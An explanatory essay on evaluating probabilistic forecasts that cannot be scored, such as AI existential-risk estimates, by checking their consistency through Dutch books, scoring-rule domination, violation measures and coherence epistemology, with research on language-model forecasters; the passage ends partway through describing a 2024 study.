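# Judging long-horizon and never-resolving forecasts, including AI risk estimates, by their consistency

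## Why some forecasts cannot be scored, and what a consistency check is

A probabilistic forecast is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that someone assigns to an event. People usually judge forecasters by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Some forecasts cannot be judged this way, or not soon enough to be useful, because the event is decades away, depends on a condition that may never hold, or concerns a decision that nobody took. Researchers have therefore turned to checking whether a forecaster's answers to logically related questions fit together, which they can do immediately. A set of probabilities is *consistent* (many authors write *coherent*) if all of them could come from one probability distribution. A *consistency check* is a set of related questions together with the condition that their probabilities must satisfy.

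Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI show why consistency checks are needed. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models (AI systems that learn from large bodies of text and answer in prose) how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10%. Kauk's question had no deadline, so we add one for our example, an AI system that puts the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 10%.

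Nobody can check that number against the outcome today, and history may not help much either. Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency gives a first estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the classes people have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, have no bearing on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Knowing where the number came from doesn't settle the matter either. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat their training data, including published expert polls, but a repeated estimate can still be right. We can, however, compare the number with the system's other answers. If the same system gives the same catastrophe a 12% chance by 2060, higher than its figure for 2100, at least one of the two numbers must be wrong, and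 we can know that before 2100.

### How forecasters normally earn a score

A forecasting question usually has a deadline and written criteria for what counts as "yes". When the deadline arrives, someone looks up what happened and *resolves* the question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard for language models as running the forecaster on questions that are still open and scoring it after they resolve. This avoids testing a model on past events, whose answers it may have seen during training.

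The most common score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a ceasefire, 30% to an interest-rate cut and 60% to a rocket launch. The ceasefire happens and the other two events do not. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average about 0.16, and a lower average is better. Somebody who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25, so researchers often treat 0.25 as the score for random guessing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149 on the questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), which resolved some months after the forecasts.

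The squaring has a purpose. If a forecaster believes the probability is $p$ but states $q$, the score she should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

and this is smallest when $q = p$. Honesty is the best policy under the Brier score, and statisticians call any score with this property a *proper* scoring rule.

Calibration is a related but separate quality. A forecaster is calibrated if about 10% of the events she calls 10% likely happen, about 70% of the events she calls 70% likely happen, and so on. Calibration doesn't measure how much she knows. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21. A person who always knows which days will be wet, and forecasts 100% or 0% accordingly, is also calibrated but gets a score of 0.

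Calibration is also a property of many forecasts together, so a single 10% forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. We would learn little even from its eventual Brier score. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the 10% forecast scores 0.01 and a rival forecast of 1% gets a better score of 0.0001. But the two forecasters had put the chance of survival at 90% and 99%, so after most of a century, the outcome would favor the 1% forecast by a factor of only 1.1.

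### Too late, void, or never observable

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities and collect scores, jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, opened a question that is due to resolve on January 2, 2100. In a copy of the page from October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters together put the chance at 1%. Most of them will be dead before they learn their score. This is a *long-horizon* question: it has a definite answer, but the answer comes too late to guide anybody's decision now. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the result as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Short-run questions about possible warning signs resolve quickly, but people can dispute what they have to do with the long-run danger. The questions that policymakers most need answered may take decades. (Kauk's original wording is worse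 off still, since without a deadline there is no day on which "no" becomes final.)

A good record on short-run questions is some reason to trust a forecaster on distant ones, but it is unclear how much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that good results on forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to the real world. Benchmark questions are also specially selected. For instance, the screening instructions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* favor questions whose answers are not almost certain and about which people will learn something before the deadline. For some subjects, there is no record to consult. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pandemic questions before 2020.

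*Conditional* questions can go unscored for a different reason. They have the form "if P happens, will Q happen?", and they are void if P does not happen. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives an example about Alphabet, Google's parent company. Forecasters thought Alphabet's market value was 56% likely to drop below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% likely if it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true, so if Bing falls short of 5%, the 56% forecast is never scored. Paleka and colleagues therefore let conditional questions resolve as yes, no, or "None".

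A conditional forecast is less likely to be scored when its condition is less likely to occur, and the conditions that matter for catastrophic risk are often very unlikely. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021) sets the threshold at 400 million people and requires the fall to come by 2100. In one copy of the page, 44 forecasters put the chance of extinction at 29%. That forecast cannot be scored if the population stays above the threshold until 2100, as most people hope it will.

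*Counterfactual* questions concern what would happen, or would have happened, under a choice that was not made. They are easy to confuse with conditional questions, as *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) shows with the example of face masks. A forecaster might predict how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government mandates masks, and how many will die if it does not. The difference between her two answers can differ from the effect of the mandate, because governments tend to mandate masks when many people are dying. Even if she is sure that masks save lives, she could reasonably predict *more* deaths with a mandate than without one. A policymaker wants to compare the same country from the same day on, with the mandate and without it, but only one of those outcomes can happen. A conditional forecast can be scored if its condition comes true, whereas the effect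 of a policy cannot be observed even after a government adopts it.

I call a question *never-resolving* if nobody will observe its answer. This can happen because the question's condition is not met, because it asks what would have followed from a choice that was not made, or because extinction leaves nobody to observe the answer.

### When "yes" leaves nobody to keep score

A question about human extinction can resolve "no" as usual, but if it resolves "yes", nobody will be left to record it. This also weakens the incentive to forecast honestly. The forecaster will not be around to be penalized if the event happens, so that case drops out of the expected Brier score from above. This leaves $(1-p)q^2$, which is smallest at $q = 0$ whatever she believes. The discussion in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a Metaculus user who concluded, half in jest, that the best strategy on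 the extinction question is to enter the lowest probability the site allows. The 1% on jzima's question may therefore be lower than the forecasters believe, though nobody knows by how much, or whether many of them care about points awarded so far in the future.

Betting markets have the same defect. In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson observed that speculators have trouble forecasting the end of the world because no one can collect afterwards. He proposed that they trade tickets to a well-stocked refuge instead, because a ticket would keep its value until close to the end. Another solution is to pay the pessimist first. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a bet in which the economist Bryan Caplan gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. Because this bet is also a loan, its terms reflect how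 much Colburn values money now as well as how likely he thinks doom is, so one cannot infer his probability of doom from the terms alone.

### What anybody can check today

In a simple example of inconsistency from Paleka and colleagues, an AI forecaster gives the Democratic and Republican parties each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. They cannot both win, so the two probabilities can add up to at most 100%. We can therefore tell that at least one of them is too high without knowing anything about American politics.

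Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the party on it wins. A forecaster who gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning should think 60 cents a fair price for either ticket, so a trader can sell her one of each for $1.20. At most one party can win, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents. A set of bets like this, which are at the forecaster's own odds but guarantee her a loss, is called a *Dutch book*. Even if nobody places the bets, the guaranteed loss shows that her forecasts contradict each other, and its size is one way to measure the contradiction.

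The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result that a forecaster's probabilities for a finite collection of events are consistent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) states this result, citing his works of 1937 and 1974. The test requires the probabilities and the logical relations between the events, but not the outcomes, so it can be applied to forecasts that cannot be scored.

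Software engineers developed a similar idea, called *metamorphic testing*. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but she knows that it must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that returns two different numbers has a bug. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the idea to AI systems whose answers people cannot verify, either because the system is better than any human at the task or because the truth is not yet known. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model does not, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check does not show which.

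They tested the method on forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time, using 380 questions and four kinds of check. They measured each violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Yes" and "no" versions of a question add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
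| Paraphrase | Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A quantity that can only move one way does so (the 100-meter world record never gets slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

When Fluri and colleagues asked the models the identical question four times, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. The last row is not directly comparable with the negation check, though. For Bayes' rule, they took the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of 0.04 already counts as a strong violation, while the negation check requires a gap of 0.2. That choice explains part of the difference between GPT-4's 10.9% on negation and its 58.8% on Bayes' rule.

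Their chess results show that a system can be extremely good at its task and still occasionally contradict itself badly. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, yet in some positions it shifted Leela's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%. Among 200,000 positions, the program's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in only 0.09% of cases. A failed check proves an error in those particular answers, but how strongly it predicts errors in the system's other answers is an empirical question.

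A passed check is harder to interpret than a failed one. Fluri and colleagues warn that, as in software testing, finding no bugs does not show that there are none, and that a future model should not be trusted absolutely because it passes simple checks. Suppose one AI system puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 4% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, and the chance of reaching 2100 without one at 90%. Another system answers 0.4%, 1% and 99%. Each set of answers is consistent, but the two systems' estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of ten, and passing the checks does not show which system, if either, is right.

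## Theory: what an inconsistency proves and what consistency leaves open

A failed consistency check shows that at least one answer is wrong, and we can compute a minimum for the forecaster's total error from the size of the violation. We can also describe exactly which errors no consistency check can detect.

### Consistent forecasts form a shape

By de Finetti's theorem, a forecaster's probabilities are consistent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. Suppose she gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to $n$ events. A bettor chooses a stake $b_i$ for each event, positive to bet on it or negative to bet against it. His profit on each bet is $b_i(1-p_i)$ if the event happens and $-b_i p_i$ if it does not.

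A forecaster is consistent if some probability distribution matches all her probabilities. Under that distribution, the bettor's average profit is zero whatever stakes he picks, so he cannot make a profit in every outcome.

The other half of the theorem is easier to see geometrically. The $n$ forecasts form a point in $n$-dimensional space. Each possible outcome is also a point in that space, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every one that doesn't. De Finetti showed that the consistent forecasts are exactly the averages of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

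For an event P and its negation, the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the consistent forecasts are the line segment between them. For an existential catastrophe by 2060 and by 2100, there are only three possible outcomes, (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), because a catastrophe by 2060 is also a catastrophe by 2100. The consistent forecasts form the triangle with these corners, and a forecast of 12% by 2060 and 10% by 2100 lies just outside it. A flat boundary separates any inconsistent forecast from the consistent ones, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the stakes for a Dutch book. Here the bettor buys a $1 ticket on 2100 for 10 cents, sells one on 2060 for 12 cents, and keeps at least 2 cents whatever happens.

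### A better forecast in every outcome

De Finetti had a parallel argument, using squared errors instead of bets, that applies even to a forecaster who dismisses Dutch books because she doesn't gamble. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, note that both arguments led him to the same notion of consistency. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2009), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the result for proper scoring rules in general. For every inconsistent forecast, there is a consistent forecast with a better total score in every possible outcome. If a forecast is already consistent, no other forecast scores at least as well in every outcome.

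Suppose a forecaster gives P a probability of 0.20 and not-P a probability of 0.90. These add up to 1.10, so she subtracts 0.05 from each to get 0.15 and 0.85.

| Outcome | Total squared error of 0.20 and 0.90 | Total squared error of 0.15 and 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| P happens | 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.450 | 0.7225 + 0.7225 = 1.445 |
| P does not happen | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.050 | 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.045 |

Her error falls by 0.005 either way, and she did not have to learn anything about P to achieve this.

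This follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Total squared error is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. The consistent forecast nearest to (0.20, 0.90) is (0.15, 0.85), and the step between them meets the line of consistent forecasts at a right angle. The two possible outcomes are the ends of that line, so whichever occurs, the old forecast's squared error exceeds the new one's by the squared length of the step, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

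If the shape has corners, the improvement can be larger in some outcomes than in others. For the forecast of 12% by 2060 and 10% by 2100, the nearest consistent forecast is 11% for both dates. Switching to it improves the score by 0.0002 if there is no catastrophe or if one happens by 2060, and by 0.0202 if one happens between the two dates.

The result depends on the scoring rule. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) summarizes the conditions as a rule that is strictly proper (only reporting your actual belief gives the best expected score), continuous, and additive across events. Absolute error fails the first condition. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone who believes 0.6 and expects an absolute error of 0.48 if she says so, but only 0.47 if she says 0.65. The argument against 0.20 and 0.90 also fails under absolute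 error. For any pair of answers to P and not-P, the total error if P is true and the total error if P is false add up to 2, so no pair can beat another in both cases.

Consistency also applies to conditional questions, which are void if their condition is not met. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) multiplies each squared error by 1 if the condition is met and by 0 if it is not, so a void question adds nothing to the forecaster's penalty. With this change, the same forecasts still qualify as consistent under the betting argument, the scoring argument, and any other bounded, continuous and strictly proper scoring rule. A forecaster's conditional probabilities can therefore be inconsistent with her other forecasts even if the condition is never met.

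### A minimum for the error, but no maximum

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, restate the result of Predd and colleagues in a form useful for evaluation. They measure a forecast's inconsistency by its distance from the nearest consistent forecast, using the distance associated with the scoring rule. Switching to that consistent forecast improves the score by at least this distance, whatever the outcome. Because error cannot be negative, the original forecast's total error must be at least as large as the distance.

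The same minimum applies if we compare the forecast with the true probabilities instead of the eventual outcome. The true probabilities are consistent, so the forecast cannot be closer to them than it is to the nearest consistent forecast. Whatever the true chance of P, at least one of the answers 0.20 and 0.90 is off by five percentage points or more. We cannot tell which. Perhaps 0.20 should have been 0.10, or 0.90 should have been 0.80, or both are off by far more.

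A consistent forecast isn't necessarily more accurate than an inconsistent one. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 passes the negation check, but if P does not happen, its total squared error is 0.5, ten times the 0.05 of the inconsistent pair 0.20 and 0.90. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that *some* consistent forecast beats 0.20 and 0.90 in both outcomes. If P does happen, 0.5 and 0.5 is much more accurate. The inconsistent pair has the lower expected error whenever the true chance of P is below about 32%.

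A consistent forecast can be as wrong as possible. Someone who gives 100% to P and 0% to not-P has a total squared error of 2, the maximum, if P is false. A forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, an example from Andrews and Sarkar, passes every possible consistency check.

Adding different kinds of check makes a forecaster less likely to pass by accident, but maybe not by as much as one would hope. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes their checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence (the rule that the probability of P must be the weighted average of its probabilities with and without Q). By our count, this forecaster passes seven of their ten checks. It fails the conditional checks, because a 50% chance of P and a 50% chance of Q given P imply a 25% chance of both, not 50%. It also fails the check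 that compares "P or Q" with P plus "Q but not P", because the last two add up to 100% and it gives "P or Q" only 50%.

Paleka and colleagues expect that few forecasters could pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent model of the world. That seems right to me, but a consistent model can still be wrong. They did find that their more consistent AI forecasters tended to be more accurate, but this is an empirical result about those forecasters and doesn't follow from the theorems.

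### How much of the error can a check reveal?

This question has an exact answer under simple assumptions. Suppose a forecaster answers $n$ questions, and each answer is the true probability plus an error. The errors are independent and have mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$. Her expected total squared error is then $n\sigma^2$.

Suppose also that $k$ equalities relate the questions, such as "these two probabilities add up to 100%", and that none follows from the others. If we ignore the limits at 0% and 100%, the consistent forecasts form a flat surface with $n-k$ dimensions. An error along the surface turns one consistent forecast into another, so no consistency check can reveal it. Only the part of the error perpendicular to the surface causes a violation.

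There are $k$ perpendicular directions. Let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be vectors of length 1 along them, at right angles to one another, and let $e$ be the list of $n$ errors. The visible part of the squared error is $\sum_j (u_j \cdot e)^2$. Because the errors are independent, each term has the average

$$E\left[(u_j\cdot e)^2\right]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_{ji}^2\,\sigma^2=\sigma^2$$

and the visible share of the expected squared error is therefore

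$$\frac{k\sigma^2}{n\sigma^2}=\frac{k}{n}.$$

A negation check has two answers and one equality, so it reveals half of the expected squared error. The equality P(P) + P(Q) = P(P or Q) + P(P and Q) relates four answers, so it reveals a quarter. Larger sets of questions can reveal more. Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked AI models about all 14 events that one can build from them. The probabilities of the four ranges must add up to 100%, so three numbers determine all 14 consistent answers. That leaves 11 independent equalities, which would reveal 11/14, or 79%, of the expected squared error.

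Consistency checks based on inequalities often miss errors. For example, the probability that an event happens by 2100 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2050. Forecasts of 4% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 pass this check, and they would pass even if both were wrong by several percentage points.

The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. If the two errors in a negation pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the visible share is $(1+\rho)/2$ instead of one half. It falls to zero at $\rho = -1$, for example when a forecaster estimates P and subtracts that number from 100% to get not-P, so that any overestimate of P produces an equal underestimate of not-P. I call an error like this a *consistent bias*, because it affects all the related answers but leaves them consistent with each other.

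Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, but an AI system puts it at 10% and the chance of no catastrophe at 90%. Both answers are wrong by nine percentage points, yet they are consistent because they sum to 100%. If each answer also has independent noise with a standard deviation of one point, the expected squared error, summed over both answers, is 0.0164. Only 0.0001 of that, or about 0.6%, shows up as inconsistency. An evaluator who asked both questions hundreds of times could estimate the noise very accurately but would learn nothing about the nine-point error.

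Consistent bias is a serious worry with language models. If Kauk is right that models repeat published expert polls when he asks them about existential risk, a model could derive all its related answers from one published figure, and any error in that figure would affect them all.

*One Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026), a preprint that its author calls a work in progress, draws the same distinction in more general terms. A forecast is internally consistent if it equals the expected outcome under the forecaster's assumed probability law, $Q$, and correct if it equals the expected outcome under the law that actually governs events, $P$. Consistency alone gives no reason to think that $Q$ and $P$ are the same.

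### Measuring the size of a violation

No real forecaster is perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model which gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next is not worthless. Researchers therefore measure how large a violation is, and the squared distance I have used so far is only one way to do this.

**The log-market arbitrage score.** Paleka and colleagues imagine that the forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices in a market. If the prices never changed, a trader could repeat a Dutch book forever and make an infinite profit. They use a *logarithmic market maker* instead, which moves its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a statement from $f$ to $p$ earns $\log p - \log f$ if the statement turns out true and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-f)$ if it turns out false. The score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee:

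$$V(f_1,\dots,f_n)=\max_{p}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\begin{cases}\log p_i-\log f_i & \text{if } i \text{ is true in } \omega\\ \log(1-p_i)-\log(1-f_i) & \text{if } i \text{ is false in } \omega\\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ is void in } \omega\end{cases}$$

Here $\omega$ runs over the logically possible outcomes and $p$ over the prices that the trader can choose.

The negation check has a closed formula. Let $f$ be the forecast for P and $g$ the forecast for not-P. The trader moves the two prices to $p$ and $1-p$. If P happens, he earns $2\log p - \log f - \log(1-g)$. If it does not, he earns $2\log(1-p) - \log(1-f) - \log g$. The worse of these two results is as good as possible when they are equal, and solving for $p$ gives

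$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\sqrt{\frac{f(1-g)}{(1-f)\,g}},\qquad V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{f(1-g)}+\sqrt{(1-f)\,g}\right).$$

For the pair 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. Their sum is 0.995, so $V$ is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if its score is at least 0.01.

For forecasts of 0.20 and 0.90, the score is 0.020, and the trader moves the price of P to 1/7, or about 0.143. The nearest forecast in squared distance was 0.15, so the best correction, like the size of the violation, can depend on the measure.

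The conditional check compares the forecast for P, the forecast for Q given P, and the forecast for both. If $m$ is the product of the first two and $h$ is the third, the score is

$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{m\,h}+\sqrt{(1-m)(1-h)}\right).$$

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a new AI treaty is signed, a 40% chance that it is violated if signed, and a 10% chance that it is both signed and violated. The first two answers imply that the last should be 20%. The score is 0.020 again because the earlier pair also gave one event both a 20% and a 10% chance, as 0.90 for not-P implies 0.10 for P.

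**The frequentist measure.** Paleka and colleagues also propose a statistical test. They imagine an ideal forecaster who simulates the world $N$ times and reports how often each event happened. Her answers contain independent random errors with variance $p(1-p)/N$, so even she would not be perfectly consistent. The measure expresses a real forecaster's violation relative to the errors that this ideal forecaster would make. For negation, it is

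$$v=\frac{|f+g-1|}{\sqrt{f(1-f)+g(1-g)+0.001}}$$

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecaster is certain. They set $N = 400$ and allow for 2.58 standard deviations, as in a 99% confidence interval, which makes the threshold 2.58 × 0.05 = 0.129. The pair 0.5 and 0.59 passes with 0.128, and the pair 0.5 and 0.6 fails with 0.143. They chose 400 so that the test would be about as strict as the log-market threshold, and the number is not an estimate of how noisy any actual model is.

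**Arbitrage profit per unit stake.** Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and limit the stakes instead. Their bettor may stake at most one unit in total, counting bets for and against. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$, and 0 otherwise. The measure is

$$\ell_\infty(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly even when there are many events. Andrews and Sarkar prove that its value equals

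$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ \left|(M\pi)_i-p_i\right|$$

where $\pi$ runs over all probability distributions on the outcomes. In words, the guaranteed profit is the smallest number $d$ such that one could make the whole forecast consistent by changing each answer by at most $d$. The proof takes two steps. The bettor's worst outcome is as bad for him as the worst probability distribution over outcomes, and the minimax theorem then lets one swap the order of the maximum and the minimum.

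In their example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the neighboring range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. The bettor buys a third of a unit on each range and sells a third of a unit on the combined event. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps a third of the gap, or 0.0111. Equivalently, raising each of the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes the forecast consistent.

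The measures treat the same gap differently. In each pair below, the answers to P and not-P miss 100% by ten percentage points.

| Answers to P and not-P | Squared distance | Profit per unit stake | Log-market score | Frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 and 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.20 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

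The last pair is arguably much the worst. A forecaster who gives P an 89% chance implies an 11% chance of not-P, eleven times the 1% she states. The log-market score and the frequentist measure reflect this because they are more sensitive near 0% and 100%. That sensitivity is an important advantage for estimates of catastrophic risk, which are mostly small, though a forecaster whose answers imply both 1% and 3% for the same event still passes under the log-market threshold.

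Profit per unit stake has a different advantage. The linear program covers every relation among the events at once, whereas Paleka and colleagues test one relation at a time. The program's value is zero only if the entire set is consistent. Adding events can never lower this value, so two models' values are comparable only if both models answered the same questions. A value of 0.0111 on this scale is also not comparable with the log-market threshold of 0.01, because the units are different.

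### Does agreement indicate truth?

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it might still be evidence of accuracy. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about beliefs and testimony, but by "coherence" they mean mutual support, or how much a set of statements make one another more likely. "The suspect owned the gun" and "the suspect's fingerprints are on the gun" support each other. A set of probabilities can be consistent even if the events are unrelated, so the philosophers' results don't apply directly, but they do clarify when agreement is evidence.

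Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and three witnesses assert it. Each is twice as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. If the witnesses are independent, the odds of 1 to 9 double three times to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. If two of them are repeating the third, the odds double only once, and the probability is 18%. If the witnesses are as likely to assert the claim when it is false as when it is true, the probability stays at 10% no matter how many of them agree.

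Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), argues that agreement has no power to establish truth without independence and some prior reliability. He goes on to argue that these two conditions are still not enough: no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of statements is the more likely to be true, even if everything else is equal. Bovens and Hartmann reached a similar conclusion in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, the probability that all $n$ statements are true, after independent witnesses have asserted them, is

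$$\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+\dots+a_nx^n}$$

where $a_i$ is the prior probability that exactly $i$ of the statements are false, and $x$ is how likely a witness is to assert a false statement relative to a true one.

Which of two sets is more likely to be true can depend on $x$, so no ranking based on the statements alone can always be right. Take two sets of three statements, each set with a 10% prior chance of being entirely true. In set A, there is a 20% chance that exactly one statement is false and a 70% chance that all three are. In set B, there is a 90% chance that exactly two are false. Set A ends up more likely to be true with mediocre witnesses ($x = 0.5$), at 35% against 31%, but set B does with good witnesses ($x = 0.1$), at 92% against 83%.

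One AI system's answers to 14 related questions are not 14 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from the same training. Asking several systems helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kauk's 241 models presumably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement around 10% may provide much less evidence than 241 independent estimates would.

Computer scientists have shown how much one can learn from agreement when the errors really are independent. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), recover the error rates of several classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) without knowing any correct answers. Suppose two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with independent errors their rate of agreement $a_{12}$ satisfies

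$$2a_{12}-1=(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2).$$

Three classifiers give three such equations in three unknowns. If the rates of agreement are 74%, 66% and 62%, the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, provided that the classifiers are right more often than not. Without that assumption, error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would fit equally well. Platanios and colleagues also relax the independence assumption, and in tests on two real datasets their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy. But the method still needs some assumption about shared errors, because three copies of the same classifier agree 100% of the time, and the equations would give each an error rate of zero.

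There is a striking example of what can go wrong when researchers treat consistency as a sign of truth. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), wanted to find out what a language model "believes" from its internal activity rather than from its answers. They trained a *probe*, a simple function that turns this activity into a probability, without telling it which statements were true. As Hess and Levine describe the method, the probe assigns $q$ to a statement and $q'$ to its negation, and training minimizes

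$$(q+q'-1)^2+\min(q,q')^2.$$

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is decisive. The hope was that truth would be the feature that meets both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proves that arbitrary features can fit the probe's loss as well as truth does. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a fruit, a probe can give 1 to the statement and 0 to its negation if the question has the property, and the reverse if it does not. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, although the property has nothing to do with truth. Farquhar and colleagues also found this problem in experiments: when they added one of two random words to the end of each text, the trained probes often detected which word had been added instead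 of the answer to the question. Hess and Levine suggest using more probes and more logically related events, so that the probabilities must obey more laws at once. That would rule out many arbitrary features, but not those that behave like a consistent set of probabilities, such as what some misinformed person believes.

### What evaluation without labels can deliver

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) argues that theorems like de Finetti's are a good foundation for evaluating AI systems without *labels* (the correct answers to the questions), because the theorems hold in both directions. Many researchers test only a few selected properties, such as negation, and a model that passes may still violate others. But if the linear program for profit per unit stake has a value of zero, some probability distribution fits every answer, so no other test can find an inconsistency in those answers.

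The guarantee covers only the answers the evaluator has collected, and a further question can always expose a new violation. Andrews suggests having a second AI model search for questions the first is likely to fail. He would also ask the same question in several wordings and count any disagreement between the answers as a violation. But he thinks the evaluator should give the model one fixed role throughout, such as a weather forecaster, since it is not clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

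Andrews extends the approach from probabilities to choices. Afriat's theorem gives the exact conditions under which someone's purchases at various prices could all come from a single set of preferences. Echenique and Saito's theorem does the same for investments under uncertainty, where the choices must fit both a set of beliefs and a set of preferences. Testing choices matters for AI systems that act on their forecasts, because a model's probabilities could be consistent even if its decisions don't follow from them.

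He says explicitly that none of this shows the beliefs are good, since the probability distribution that fits a model's answers could be any distribution. He proposes consistency tests as a complement to tests against real outcomes. A model can be consistent or well calibrated on many events without being both.

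## Studies with known answers: whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate

The theorems do not show whether consistent forecasters tend to be accurate in practice. Researchers can test this by asking questions whose answers they already have and measuring each forecaster's consistency and accuracy. If more consistent forecasters are more accurate on these questions, consistency might also be evidence of accuracy on questions that nobody can score.

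### Ten checks on questions from 2024

Paleka and colleagues assembled two sets of questions. For the first, they took more than 500 questions from Metaculus and a similar website, Manifold, that had resolved on schedule between May 1 and August 15, 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then screened out those that had vague criteria or were not about real events, which left 242.

For the second set, they had a language model write questions from news articles published in July and August 2024. Articles usually report things that happened, so most questions written from them have the answer "yes". A forecaster could then score well by always giving high probabilities. To prevent this, the model also wrote variants that changed a key detail, such as the place or the organization. They looked up the answers with an AI search tool from Perplexity, which had an error rate below 5% in their tests. They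 used 1,000 of these questions.

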